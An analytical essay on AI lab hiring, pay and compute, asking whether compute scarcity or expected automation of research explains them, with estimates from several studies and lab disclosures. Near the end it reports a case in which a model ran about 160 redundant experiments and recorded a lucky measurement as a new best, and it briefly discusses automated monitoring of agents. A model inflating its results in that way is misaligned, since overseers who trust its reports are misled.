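In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of about $18 billion a year. A researcher who made all of that compute 1% more useful would be worth about $180 million a year, because Anthropic could get the same results with 1% less of it.

No researcher affects all of this compute, since some of the chips answer customers' requests. Anthropic spent most of its compute bill on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If research took two-thirds of the bill, that was about $12 billion a year, and a 1% improvement would be worth $120 million. Final training runs probably account for little of that spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final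 runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments.

Even $120 million is too high for nearly everyone, because it assumes one person improves every team's experiments. A researcher might instead direct a twentieth of the compute, or $600 million a year. To be worth $60 million, roughly the yearly average of Meta's offer to Matt Deitke, that researcher would have to make this compute 10% more useful, which is a lot to expect from one person but not absurd.

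The same arithmetic applies to ordinary researchers. If Anthropic has 1,000 to 2,400 research staff, as the rough estimates above imply, each has an average of $5 million to $12 million of research compute a year. A researcher who earns $1 million would cover her pay by making her share 8% to 20% more useful, even if she contributed nothing else.

### Can people make up for missing experiments?

A lab short of chips could hire more people to design each experiment carefully, find bugs before a run starts, and learn more from small tests. If that works well, scarce compute is a reason to hire many researchers. If it doesn't, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips, and the lab should want only a few very good ones.

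In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well people can stand in for compute. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They used the same kind of production function as in the last section to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research compute and people.

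Write *K* for a lab's research compute, *H* for its staff, *w* for their average pay and *p* for the price of a unit of compute. If a lab buys the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wants, then

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ · ln(*w*/*p*).

Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, if pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a lab uses six times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute triples relative to its spending on people.

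But an experiment on a frontier model needs more compute every year, because the models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near frontier scale that a lab can run. That number is proportional to *K*/*T*, where *T* is the compute that the lab uses to train its models. The equation becomes

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ · ln(*w*/*p*) + (1 − σ) · ln *T*.

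The estimate of σ now fell to −0.10.

The answer reverses because a unit of compute can become cheaper while a frontier-scale experiment becomes more expensive. Suppose pay stays the same, the price of a unit of compute halves, and a lab that used to spend equally on people and compute now spends twice as much on compute as on people. The lab has shifted its budget towards something that became cheaper, which is what buyers do with substitutes. Now suppose that a frontier model also needs ten times as many units as before, so one frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much. If we count experiments instead of units, the same spending is a shift towards something that became more expensive, which is what happens when buyers can't manage without it.

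A negative σ makes no sense in the model, because it would mean that labs respond to higher pay by using more people relative to experiments. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 by another method, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, people and experiments are perfect complements, so more researchers without more frontier-scale experiments would add nothing.

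| Data used | σ, with research compute as the input | σ, with frontier-scale experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make people and compute mild complements even in the first version. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above 1 by less than one standard error.

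The second version looks steadier partly because of how Whitfill and Wu filled a gap in the data. They set every lab's research compute at a third of its training compute in every year, based on one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. As they acknowledge, this means the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab can run never changes. Because they assume *K* rises in proportion to *T*, only changes in headcount can move the estimate of σ away from zero. The headcounts are also weak data, because they include everyone from researchers to office managers.

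Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether labs need more experiment compute as their training runs grow, which is the point on which the two versions differ. Ideally, they write, a lab would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or double both.

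A survey like that could show whether σ is near zero, but not much more. With equal weights in the production function, doubling the researchers alone would not raise research output if σ is 0, but would raise it by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58. Managers' guesses are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish 33% from 47%.

Whitfill and Wu's model also treats all researchers as equally good, so it can't measure the value of research taste, even with a reliable estimate of σ. That estimate would still help predict how many researchers a lab wants when it is short of chips.

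### What researchers expected from unlimited labour

The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 gave less formal estimates. They thought that if research labour increased 900-fold and compute grew as before, AI progress might go 2 to 20 times as fast. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, and another expected 60 years of progress to take three. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments already had to wait for chips.

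In the production function with equal weights, 900 times the labour and unchanged compute would double research output if σ is 0.5, and multiply it by 30 if σ is 1. If the pace of progress is the same as research output, which is a generous assumption, the researchers' range corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and a little under 1. On that reading, compute is a serious bottleneck, but extra labour still helps a good deal.

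The interviewees disagreed about how much experiments could improve, which matters more for pay. Two thought better design would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10% to 15%. Two others thought it could make that part at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One interviewee said that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

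If that is right, the best researcher at a lab can't be much better at choosing experiments than a competent colleague, so scarce compute is a poor explanation for paying her 60 times as much. Scarce compute would still be a good reason to employ competent people. If better experiment design made Anthropic's research compute 15% more useful, the gain would be worth about $1.8 billion a year.

Forethought warns that its sample was small and came from its own professional networks, and that the interviewees probably expected faster progress than most researchers do. They also spoke before AI agents could do much research, so they had to imagine what such help would be like. Researchers at the same companies could give much better-informed answers now.

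### The engineers whom labs did not hire

In an online debate in January 2025, two people disagreed about what labs' hiring shows about the value of AI engineers. One doubted that AI would soon speed up research dramatically. This sceptic argued that labs had vast amounts of money and would already have hired masses of competent engineers if a shortage of engineering were holding back research. Since they had not, the sceptic concluded that engineering was not the bottleneck and that AI that did more of it would not help much. In the sceptic's view, progress depended on picking the right idea and having the chips to test it, and those chips were presumably already busy around the clock.

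The other replied that labs would love to have engineers who worked almost for free, ten times as fast and without sleep. Hiring more people doesn't provide that. Ten engineers can work on ten separate problems at once, but if ten steps depend on one another, they can't finish them all in the time one person takes for the first. Engineers can also rewrite experiments to use less compute, which eases the shortage the sceptic had in mind.

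The reply included a cost estimate for 50 copies of a leading model of the time. If each copy wrote 70 tokens (word fragments) a second for a quarter of the day and spent the rest waiting for experiments, the 50 copies would cost about $400,000 a year, or $8,000 each, at $15 per million tokens. This leaves out the cost of the text that the copies read, but it uses the price customers paid, which is presumably higher than a lab's own cost.

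The reply seems right about what hiring can show. A lab that declines to hire another engineer at $1 million shows that it values her work at less than $1 million, but it might still pay $8,000 for similar work.

As the sceptic argues, scarce compute would still limit how much the lab gains. If an engineer spends half her time waiting for chips, doing the rest of her work ten times as fast raises her output only 1.8-fold.

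The record number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in September 2026 suggests that a shortage of engineering held back some research. OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, and the count doesn't separate large experiments from small ones. But Forethought's interviewees said the time needed to write code usually limited small experiments. AI agents may therefore have removed that limit while leaving large experiments as scarce as before.

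### AI researchers need chips too

The sceptic in that debate also pointed out that AI systems working as engineers would use some of the chips a lab needs for experiments, whereas people don't need chips to think. In principle, this could make a lab prefer people even for work that AI can do.

Tadepalli (2026) models this choice in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, AI can do some, and the lab has a fixed stock of chips for running the AI. Extra copies of the AI can't make up for a task it can't do, just as no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

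As AI becomes able to do more tasks, the lab spreads the same chips over more of them, so each automated task gets less AI labour. If the lab has *L* researchers and its chips can supply as much labour as *X* researchers, then once AI can do more than a share *X*/(*L* + *X*) of the tasks, the lab gets more done by moving some researchers back to tasks that AI can do.

For example, a lab with 1,000 researchers and enough chips for another 1,000 researchers' worth of AI labour reaches this point when AI can do 50% of the tasks. If AI can do 80%, people will still do some of the tasks that AI could do. With ten times as much AI labour, the lab reaches this point at 91%. So a lab may employ people on a task only because it lacks the chips to automate it.

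But AI labour currently looks too cheap for this to explain much of the hiring. At the prices and speeds in the January 2025 calculation, one copy working without a break costs about $33,000 a year. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic was running at any one time would cost about $1 billion, or 8% of its research compute. These figures are rough, since newer models may cost several times as much. But if ten such copies could do everything an ordinary researcher does, together they would cost a third of the researcher's pay. AI labour is also getting cheaper. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the work AI can do with a given amount of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5-fold to more than sevenfold.

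Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run the AI but not those that run experiments, which can cost far more. A researcher who keeps 2,000 chips busy all year at $2 an hour each uses $35 million of compute. An AI doing her job would need those chips too. If it chose worse experiments and had to run twice as many to get the same result, the lab would spend an extra $35 million, and the savings on her salary would hardly matter.

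METR observed something like this on a small scale in July 2026. It set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The starting record was about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to cut the time by another 1%. It then spent more than $10,000 on agent runs to find the budget at which people became better value than agents. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the agent's model.

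Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. METR thinks its setup was partly responsible, since the agents had constant access to a large set of chips and probably used them wastefully. But it doubts that a less wasteful setup would have let them get much further. The two oldest models made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation in training time. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. Labs have since released stronger models, so the budget at which people become better value than agents has probably risen.

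Scarce compute therefore gives labs a reason to prefer people to AI mainly when people choose experiments better. If AI chose equally well, its experiments would need no more compute than theirs, and its own reasoning would add little to the total.

### Would a lab short of chips hire so fast?

With a fixed supply of chips, every new researcher leaves less computing power for the others. If 100 researchers share $1 billion of compute, each has $10 million. If the lab hires another 170, each has $3.7 million. Such a lab should pay a few excellent people very well and hire hardly anyone else. Meta's small superintelligence group, with its many chips per person, fits this description, but Anthropic, whose staff grew about 2.7-fold in a year, doesn't seem to.

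But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing quickly. It spent 3.8 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, when it spent $2.334 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even with all the hiring, this spending rose by about 40% per employee. The rise per researcher was probably larger, because research staff seem to have grown no faster than the company as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar figures for the industry, where the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and frontier labs' staff is growing two- to threefold.

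If people and compute are complements, a lab whose compute nearly quadruples will want more people to use it. The rapid growth in compute can then explain some of the ordinary hiring, while scarcity alone would have limited it.

However, the number of frontier-scale experiments that labs can run per employee may be falling. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though there is little public data after 2024. If that pace has continued, a stock of chips that grows 3.3-fold a year can run about a quarter fewer frontier-scale experiments each year. With staff growing 2.5-fold a year, the number per employee falls by about 70% a year.

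If extra researchers were useless without more large experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, labs would have had little reason to keep hiring them. Labs evidently expect new researchers to achieve something by running smaller experiments or by reducing the computing power that large ones need.

A shortage of chips also gives a lab a strong reason to replace its researchers as soon as AI chooses experiments better than they do. If a model could make Anthropic's research compute 1% more useful than its researchers can, switching to it would be worth about $120 million a year, not counting savings on pay.

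## Would a lab that expects to automate research still hire now?

A lab that expects AI to take over its research in two years might still hire researchers today as aggressively as one that expects to depend on people for decades.

### What the labs plan

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Bellan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025). OpenAI's target date for the researcher is now March 2028.

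OpenAI has met the first target by its own definition. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the intern can carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but only under human direction, so people still have plenty to do. In more than half the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

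By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The cost of the agents may be more informative. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. At those prices, the heaviest users' agents cost more than the roughly $1 million an ordinary researcher earns, and OpenAI was willing to pay for both the agents and the researchers.

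Anthropic calls its version of the goal "closing the loop". Its *When AI builds itself* describes this as a possible future stage in which agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude, and dates it only "20XX?". But Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there.

Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it amended the prospectus to say that it had met a threshold for automated research in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can meet this threshold by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that. A company can also meet the threshold by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace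 of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

Such claims are hard to judge when they come from a prospectus. Companies list many risks because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, and IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) mentions the suspicion that talk of self-improving AI also helps to sell shares. The admission that Mythos 5.2 can't replace the staff is easier to believe because it doesn't help to sell shares. It is also more direct evidence than any pay package that people were still needed.

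In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He put the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark thinks AI can already do much of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but is less sure about research. He suspects that radical new ideas may not be necessary, because most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

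Clark drew mainly on public evidence and said he reached his conclusion reluctantly, though he has a large financial interest in Anthropic. Lermen (2026) quotes his estimate in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* and reminds readers that statements from commercial labs need to be read in context.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including computer science, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identifies Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official forecast of this kind. Since making the forecast, Anthropic has hired more than 3,000 people. If the forecast was sincere, a lab can expect to automate research within two years and still hire very quickly.

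### Why such a lab might hire more

AI doesn't yet automate research on its own, so a lab that wants to automate it soon still needs people to do that work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every serious lab wants to automate itself and describes two ways to do it. A lab can record what its researchers do at their keyboards and train models to imitate them. It can also train models by trial and error on the whole research process, from idea to code to experiment to result, so that they learn which ideas are good.

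A model can only imitate skills that someone has demonstrated, and someone has to design the research problems it practises on. Good researchers can help with both. A researcher with excellent judgement could be worth much more to the lab than her own experiments, because every copy of the model might pick up some of that judgement. The essay only infers that labs are probably using researchers to train models in this way, and it concedes that research taste is hard to train because an idea's results take a long time to arrive.

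Finishing first may also matter more than it would for an ordinary product. In Lermen's simplest model, AI's research ability *C* grows in proportion to itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*.

Ability then doubles at regular intervals. Lermen estimates that effective compute, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of algorithms, currently doubles about every 3.7 months. At that rate, a lab that is six months ahead has about three times its rival's effective compute. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead would give the lab 64 times its rival's effective compute.

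That would make even a few weeks' lead very valuable. But Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited chip supply or diminishing returns to ideas might prevent such fast growth, and a rival could catch up by copying the leader's methods.

Once agents do most of the work, a lab still needs people who know enough about research to direct them. It also needs to check the agents' work, but hiring more reviewers won't help much. Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Even 2,000 researchers would face 5,000 times more than they could read. A few people who can build automated monitoring would therefore be more useful to the lab. Anthropic's safety policy includes plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour.

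Some researchers may keep their jobs even after AI can do them. According to IT之家, Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it doesn't plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. A company that follows this plan would keep employing people to oversee the AI, and an outsider could easily mistake that for a sign that AI still wasn't good enough to do the research.

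Hiring too many people is also easier to correct than hiring too few, because a lab can dismiss staff later but may not be able to catch up once it has fallen behind.

### A $250 million hire

Suppose a lab hires a researcher for $250 million over four years, paid in equal instalments. She adds $100 million a year to the company's value until AI takes over her work at the end of the second year. If the lab still owes her the full $250 million, it loses $50 million, because she has added only $200 million.

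Suppose the first lab to automate research wins a prize worth $1 trillion. A $50 million hire then breaks even if it raises the lab's chance of winning by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000.

Hiring her is worthwhile even without the prize if the lab can stop paying her when AI takes over her work. She would cost the lab $125 million for two years and leave it $75 million better off.

| AI takes over her work | Value she adds | Lab's gain if it owes her all $250 million | Lab's gain if it can stop paying |
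|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $100 million | −$150 million | $37.5 million |
| After 2 years | $200 million | −$50 million | $75 million |
| After 3 years | $300 million | $50 million | $112.5 million |
| Not within 4 years | $400 million | $150 million | $150 million |

If a lab can stop paying a researcher once it no longer needs her, hiring her is profitable no matter when automation comes, because each year of her work is worth more than a year of her pay. We can therefore infer something about when the lab expects automation only from money it must pay whether or not it still needs her.

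If Clark's forecast means a 30% chance of full automation by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, and the yearly risk then stays the same, a researcher who signed a four-year contract at the end of 2026 could expect about 1.9 years of useful work. At $100 million a year, a lab with these beliefs would guarantee her up to $190 million, compared with $400 million from a lab that ruled out automation. That $210 million gap would be very hard to detect, because reports of a single package can differ by more than that.

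The table treats early automation as bad luck, but the lab may be hiring her to cause it. If her work brings automation forward from the end of year three to the end of year two, the lab loses $100 million of her output but gets its automated researchers a year sooner.

The trillion-dollar prize is the weakest part of the example. Nobody can measure whether a researcher changes a lab's chance of winning by one in 20,000 or one in 200,000, so a chief executive could use this argument to justify almost any offer. The lab could also improve its chances by spending the money on chips, so the researcher is worth hiring only if she helps more than $250 million of computing power would.

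### Why it might hire less

New employees take time to become useful. Suppose a researcher on $1 million a year needs six months to learn a lab's systems. If AI will take over her work in five years, the lab pays about $1.1 million for each useful year. If AI will take over in one year, it pays $1 million for half a year's work, or $2 million per useful year. The lab also loses the time colleagues spend training her, though AI agents that answer technical questions have probably reduced that time.

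A lab that expects automation to make it far more valuable should be reluctant to pay researchers in stock rather than cash. If it grants a researcher $4 million in stock and the stock then rises tenfold, she ends up with $40 million that would otherwise belong to the other shareholders, whereas paying her in cash would have cost them only $4 million.

Stock accounted for most of the rise in Anthropic's personnel costs, although the company seems to have had enough money to pay in cash. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that in October 2026. The use of stock is slight evidence against the idea that Anthropic privately expected its value to rise enormously. The evidence is weak because start-ups customarily pay in stock, and recruits who also expected the rise would have demanded far more than $4 million in cash to give up the stock.

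Layoffs would also be painful for a lab. Dismissed researchers could take what they know to a rival at the most dangerous point in the race, and remaining staff might leave or stop cooperating. To avoid this, a lab might keep paying people it no longer needed. Keeping 2,000 research staff for two extra years at $1 million each per year would cost $4 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

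None of these costs is a strong reason for a rich lab in a close race to stop hiring people who can speed up automation. They matter more when the lab is considering someone who would take two or three years to become good at the job.

### What researchers ask for

Researchers have expectations too. According to The Next Web, some of those who wanted a lab's stock before it went public sensed "a closing window". This may refer to the time left before the stock market listing rather than the time left in their careers, but fear of fast progress is clearly common at the labs. The same article mentions a letter, signed by more than 1,300 lab employees, warning that AI development could move faster than people's ability to control it.

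People who expect their skills to lose value have a reason to ask for more money now. Suppose a professor earns $200,000 a year and could keep her job for another 20 years, for a total of $4 million. A lab offers her work that she expects AI to take over in two years, and she couldn't go back to the university afterwards. Ignoring interest, she would need $2 million a year to break even.

However, this explanation works only if her old job would have lasted. If she thinks AI will replace professors in two years as well, she gives up only $400,000 by leaving and would accept anything above $200,000 a year. An OpenAI researcher considering a move to Meta is in much the same position, since automation threatens both jobs about equally. So fear of automation is a poor explanation for the pay packages Meta used to hire people from other labs.

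If researchers expect their high pay to end soon, that could even push pay down now. Someone who expects to earn $1 million a year for only two more years has a strong reason to put off a sabbatical or early retirement, and if many researchers do this, labs have more people to choose from. A researcher also can't get more than she is worth to the highest bidder, however much she wants.

Expectations probably have more influence on the form of a researcher's pay. A researcher who thinks her lab will automate research can protect herself by owning shares in the lab, which should rise in value as her skills become less valuable. She loses that protection if the lab dismisses her before the shares vest, so the vesting schedule should matter a lot to her.

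### What contract terms can show

Meta offered Matt Deitke a four-year contract and Andrew Tulloch one of at least six years. If Meta can stop paying early, a long contract commits it to very little, so the length of these offers is weak evidence that it expected to need either researcher for that long.

A long contract could be a sign that the lab expects automation sooner than the recruit does. Suppose the lab sees a 20% chance that it will still want her in the fourth year, while she puts the chance at 80%. A promise of $50 million for that year costs the lab $10 million on average but is worth $40 million to her. The lab can make its offer look generous by moving money into years it doesn't expect to pay for.

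If the beliefs were reversed, both sides would gain if the lab paid her earlier. The promise would cost the lab $40 million on average and be worth only $10 million to her. If the lab paid her $25 million at signing instead, each side would come out $15 million ahead. So upfront pay can mean the recruit worries about automation more than the lab does. As much as $100 million of Deitke's $250 million may have come in the first year, but we can't tell whether he or Meta wanted that.

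So the timing of pay is better evidence of how the two sides' expectations differ than of when either side expects automation. The timing also has several ordinary explanations.

Four-year stock grants were standard in Silicon Valley long before anyone tried to automate AI research. Labs use long vesting periods because they risk losing people. The Next Web reported that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines in a year, and that prize recruits had left Meta's superintelligence team, several of them for OpenAI. Upfront payment and faster vesting may just be responses to rival bids.

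Stock market listings also affect contract terms. Before a listing, researchers want to receive shares early, while the price is low. Afterwards, they can sell vested shares fairly easily, so they have less need for cash. A change in Anthropic's contracts in 2027 might therefore have more to do with its listing than with Claude's abilities.

The most useful clue to a lab's expectations would be what it owes a researcher it dismisses because AI can do her job. If Meta had to pay Tulloch for six years even after dismissing him, it would have risked that money on his remaining useful, or at least on his early work being worth the whole sum. But the leaked terms mostly concern what recruits lose by leaving early or missing targets.

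### Does this explanation fit anything a lab might do?

A sceptic can fairly object that neither hiring nor a halt in hiring supports this explanation, because its proponents could read the first as preparation for automation and the second as a sign that automation has arrived.

The complaint is right that a recruiting drive isn't evidence that a lab expects automation soon. Support for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the target dates and OpenAI's heavy spending on agents. But the explanation can weaken the sceptic's inference, because a lab that expects fast automation and one that expects slow automation might both be hiring this year.

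A lab that expects to automate research by 2028 should still hire somewhat differently from one that expects slow automation. It should resist guaranteeing anyone's pay until 2031, however badly it wants that person now. A lab that expects slow automation would give the guarantee more readily, especially if it also kept a star researcher away from rivals. The lab that expects automation by 2028 should also put unusually many of its best people to work on automating research, even if its next product suffers, while the other would assign them only as far as that work was as worthwhile as other projects.

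The two labs should also react differently if each learns that automated researchers will arrive five years later than it thought. The lab hiring for an imminent race would have less reason to hurry, so it might lower its pay offers and become more willing to train beginners. The other would hardly change its plans, because it never expected automated researchers soon.

If OpenAI spends 2027 guaranteeing new researchers' pay until 2031, even if it dismisses them, it will be hard to believe that it expects to stop needing them in 2028, its target date. Ordinary four-year stock grants wouldn't cast the same doubt, because they stop vesting when someone leaves.

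## Which hiring patterns would tell the explanations apart?

AI may add little to research, or it may complement researchers. Labs may expect AI to replace researchers within a few years, or they may already be replacing them. Pay and staff numbers would probably rise under several of these explanations, but the explanations differ on whom a lab would hire, how much computing power it would buy per researcher, whose pay would rise and why people would lose their jobs.

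| Explanation | Junior share of research hires | Research staff relative to compute | Engineers' pay relative to research leads' | Reasons labs give for layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds little | Steady | Falls only if chips get cheaper or experiments get bigger | Steady | Budgets, failed projects, reorganisation |
| AI complements researchers | Falls if AI does beginners' tasks | Falls, though staff may still grow | Falls if AI codes better than it chooses experiments | Few layoffs, for ordinary reasons |
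| Labs expect replacement soon | Falls early, because training takes time to pay off | Falls, with many staff working on automation | Holds up for engineers who build automated researchers | Few layoffs until AI is ready |
| Labs are replacing researchers now | Close to zero | Falls sharply as staff shrink | Falls sharply until AI can do the leads' work too | AI does the work, though a lab may call it a reorganisation |

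These predictions overlap a good deal, especially in the two middle rows. Different explanations can also be right about different jobs at the same lab.

### Who gets hired

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Reason magazine that the company hires more people with long experience than it used to "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Clark's remark doesn't rule out some junior hiring, despite the headline. But if he is right, Claude is replacing some junior staff Anthropic would otherwise have hired and complementing senior staff.

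LinkedIn data fit his account. Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* describes an analysis of 5,306 profiles that listed Anthropic as the current employer. Of these, 1,680 belonged to engineers, who had a median of 12.2 years' experience before they joined. Only 50 of the engineers (3%) had less than three years. These figures come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the junior share has fallen. They also cover only engineers, so they are weak evidence about research scientists, who often join a lab straight from a doctorate.

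Anthropic may also just be doing what the rest of the industry does. Entry-level hiring at 12 of the largest technology companies has fallen about 65% since 2019, according to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026), which uses figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Most of that fall came before AI agents could do much of a junior programmer's job. SignalFire (2025) found that by 2024 big technology companies were already hiring less than half as many new graduates as in 2019, partly because of tighter budgets.

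A low junior share therefore doesn't show much by itself. Comparing jobs within one lab would reveal more. If the junior share fell quickly among researchers but stayed the same among salespeople, AI would be a more likely cause than a general preference for experience. Even then, the comparison couldn't show whether the lab expected AI to replace its senior researchers next.

Labs also take on beginners through paid fellowships and residencies. Anthropic's fellowship lasts about four months and OpenAI's residency six. These programmes could mean that labs still need junior researchers, or that labs don't want to commit to them for long. They also work as long job interviews, which would be useful under any of the four explanations. The number of fellows matters less than how many get permanent jobs afterwards. If a lab kept taking 100 fellows a year but hired only 10 of them, down from 40,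 that would suggest its need for junior staff had fallen, unless the fellows had got worse or the lab had run short of money.

### Compute per researcher

A lab that replaces people with AI should end up with fewer researchers and more chips. But a lab whose researchers merely get a lot of help from AI should buy more chips too, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. He uses a model in which

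software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, from people and AI together, and *K* is research compute.

Suppose AI doubles the labour that the same staff can supply. With no extra compute, progress becomes about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. Each additional chip also becomes 46% more valuable, because researchers have more ideas to test on it. If chip prices and the value of progress stay the same, the lab should keep buying chips until it has twice as many. Compute per researcher then doubles with no change in headcount.

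So we can't tell from a fall in staff relative to compute whether AI is helping researchers or replacing them. To tell the two apart, we would need to see a lab cut its research staff while its compute kept growing, and Anthropic's research staff has almost certainly grown.

Spending data would be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI for research. If the money for running AI came out of the salary budget, that would suggest AI was replacing people. If both budgets grew, the lab would probably think that people and AI make each other more productive, at least for now.

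### Engineers' pay and Meta's job cuts

If AI writes code well but chooses experiments badly, research leads' pay should rise relative to engineers'. It is hard to tell whether it has, because labs don't publish pay by job and the figures employees report mix different grades and years. A wider gap would also fit both complementarity and replacement. A narrower gap would be more surprising, and could mean that AI had become good at choosing experiments or that labs badly needed engineers to keep their growing stock of chips running.

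In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit. Alexandr Wang, who led the unit, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. The cuts affected Meta's older research lab and its product and infrastructure teams, but not the small new group that included many of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense that summer.

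Wang blamed bureaucracy, which fits Zuckerberg's wish for a small group with a lot of chips. That same month, Meta cut jobs in the department that reviews its products for privacy and other risks, and Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that more automated reviews had reduced the need for some roles. Because Meta was willing to cite automation there, Wang's different explanation is a modest reason to believe that AI wasn't yet doing the work of the 600.

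Stated reasons are weak evidence, though, since a company trying to recruit researchers may prefer to cite reorganisation. A better test is whether the company later hires for the same jobs. If Meta never refilled the posts and its research output held up for a year, either AI had taken over the work or Meta hadn't needed much of it.

### Could AI replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic has asked some of its staff whether its latest model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could not, relying mainly on the answers of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) had serious doubts about this survey because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had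 also counted one missing answer as a no.

In April, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 employees about its next major model, Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and instructions. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with the respondents would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model. That may be right, but if a company follows up only with people who say yes, the follow-up can't raise the number.

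Even if the 18 were a random sample with one yes, the share of research staff who hold that view could be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%.

The weaknesses the employees reported are more informative than the count. They said the model was worse than entry-level staff at managing vague week-long projects, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking results. The company also described a case in which the model finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments. Most reran identical code, and the model recorded an unusually lucky measurement as a new best. A model that does this could be very productive under supervision but couldn't safely run a project alone.

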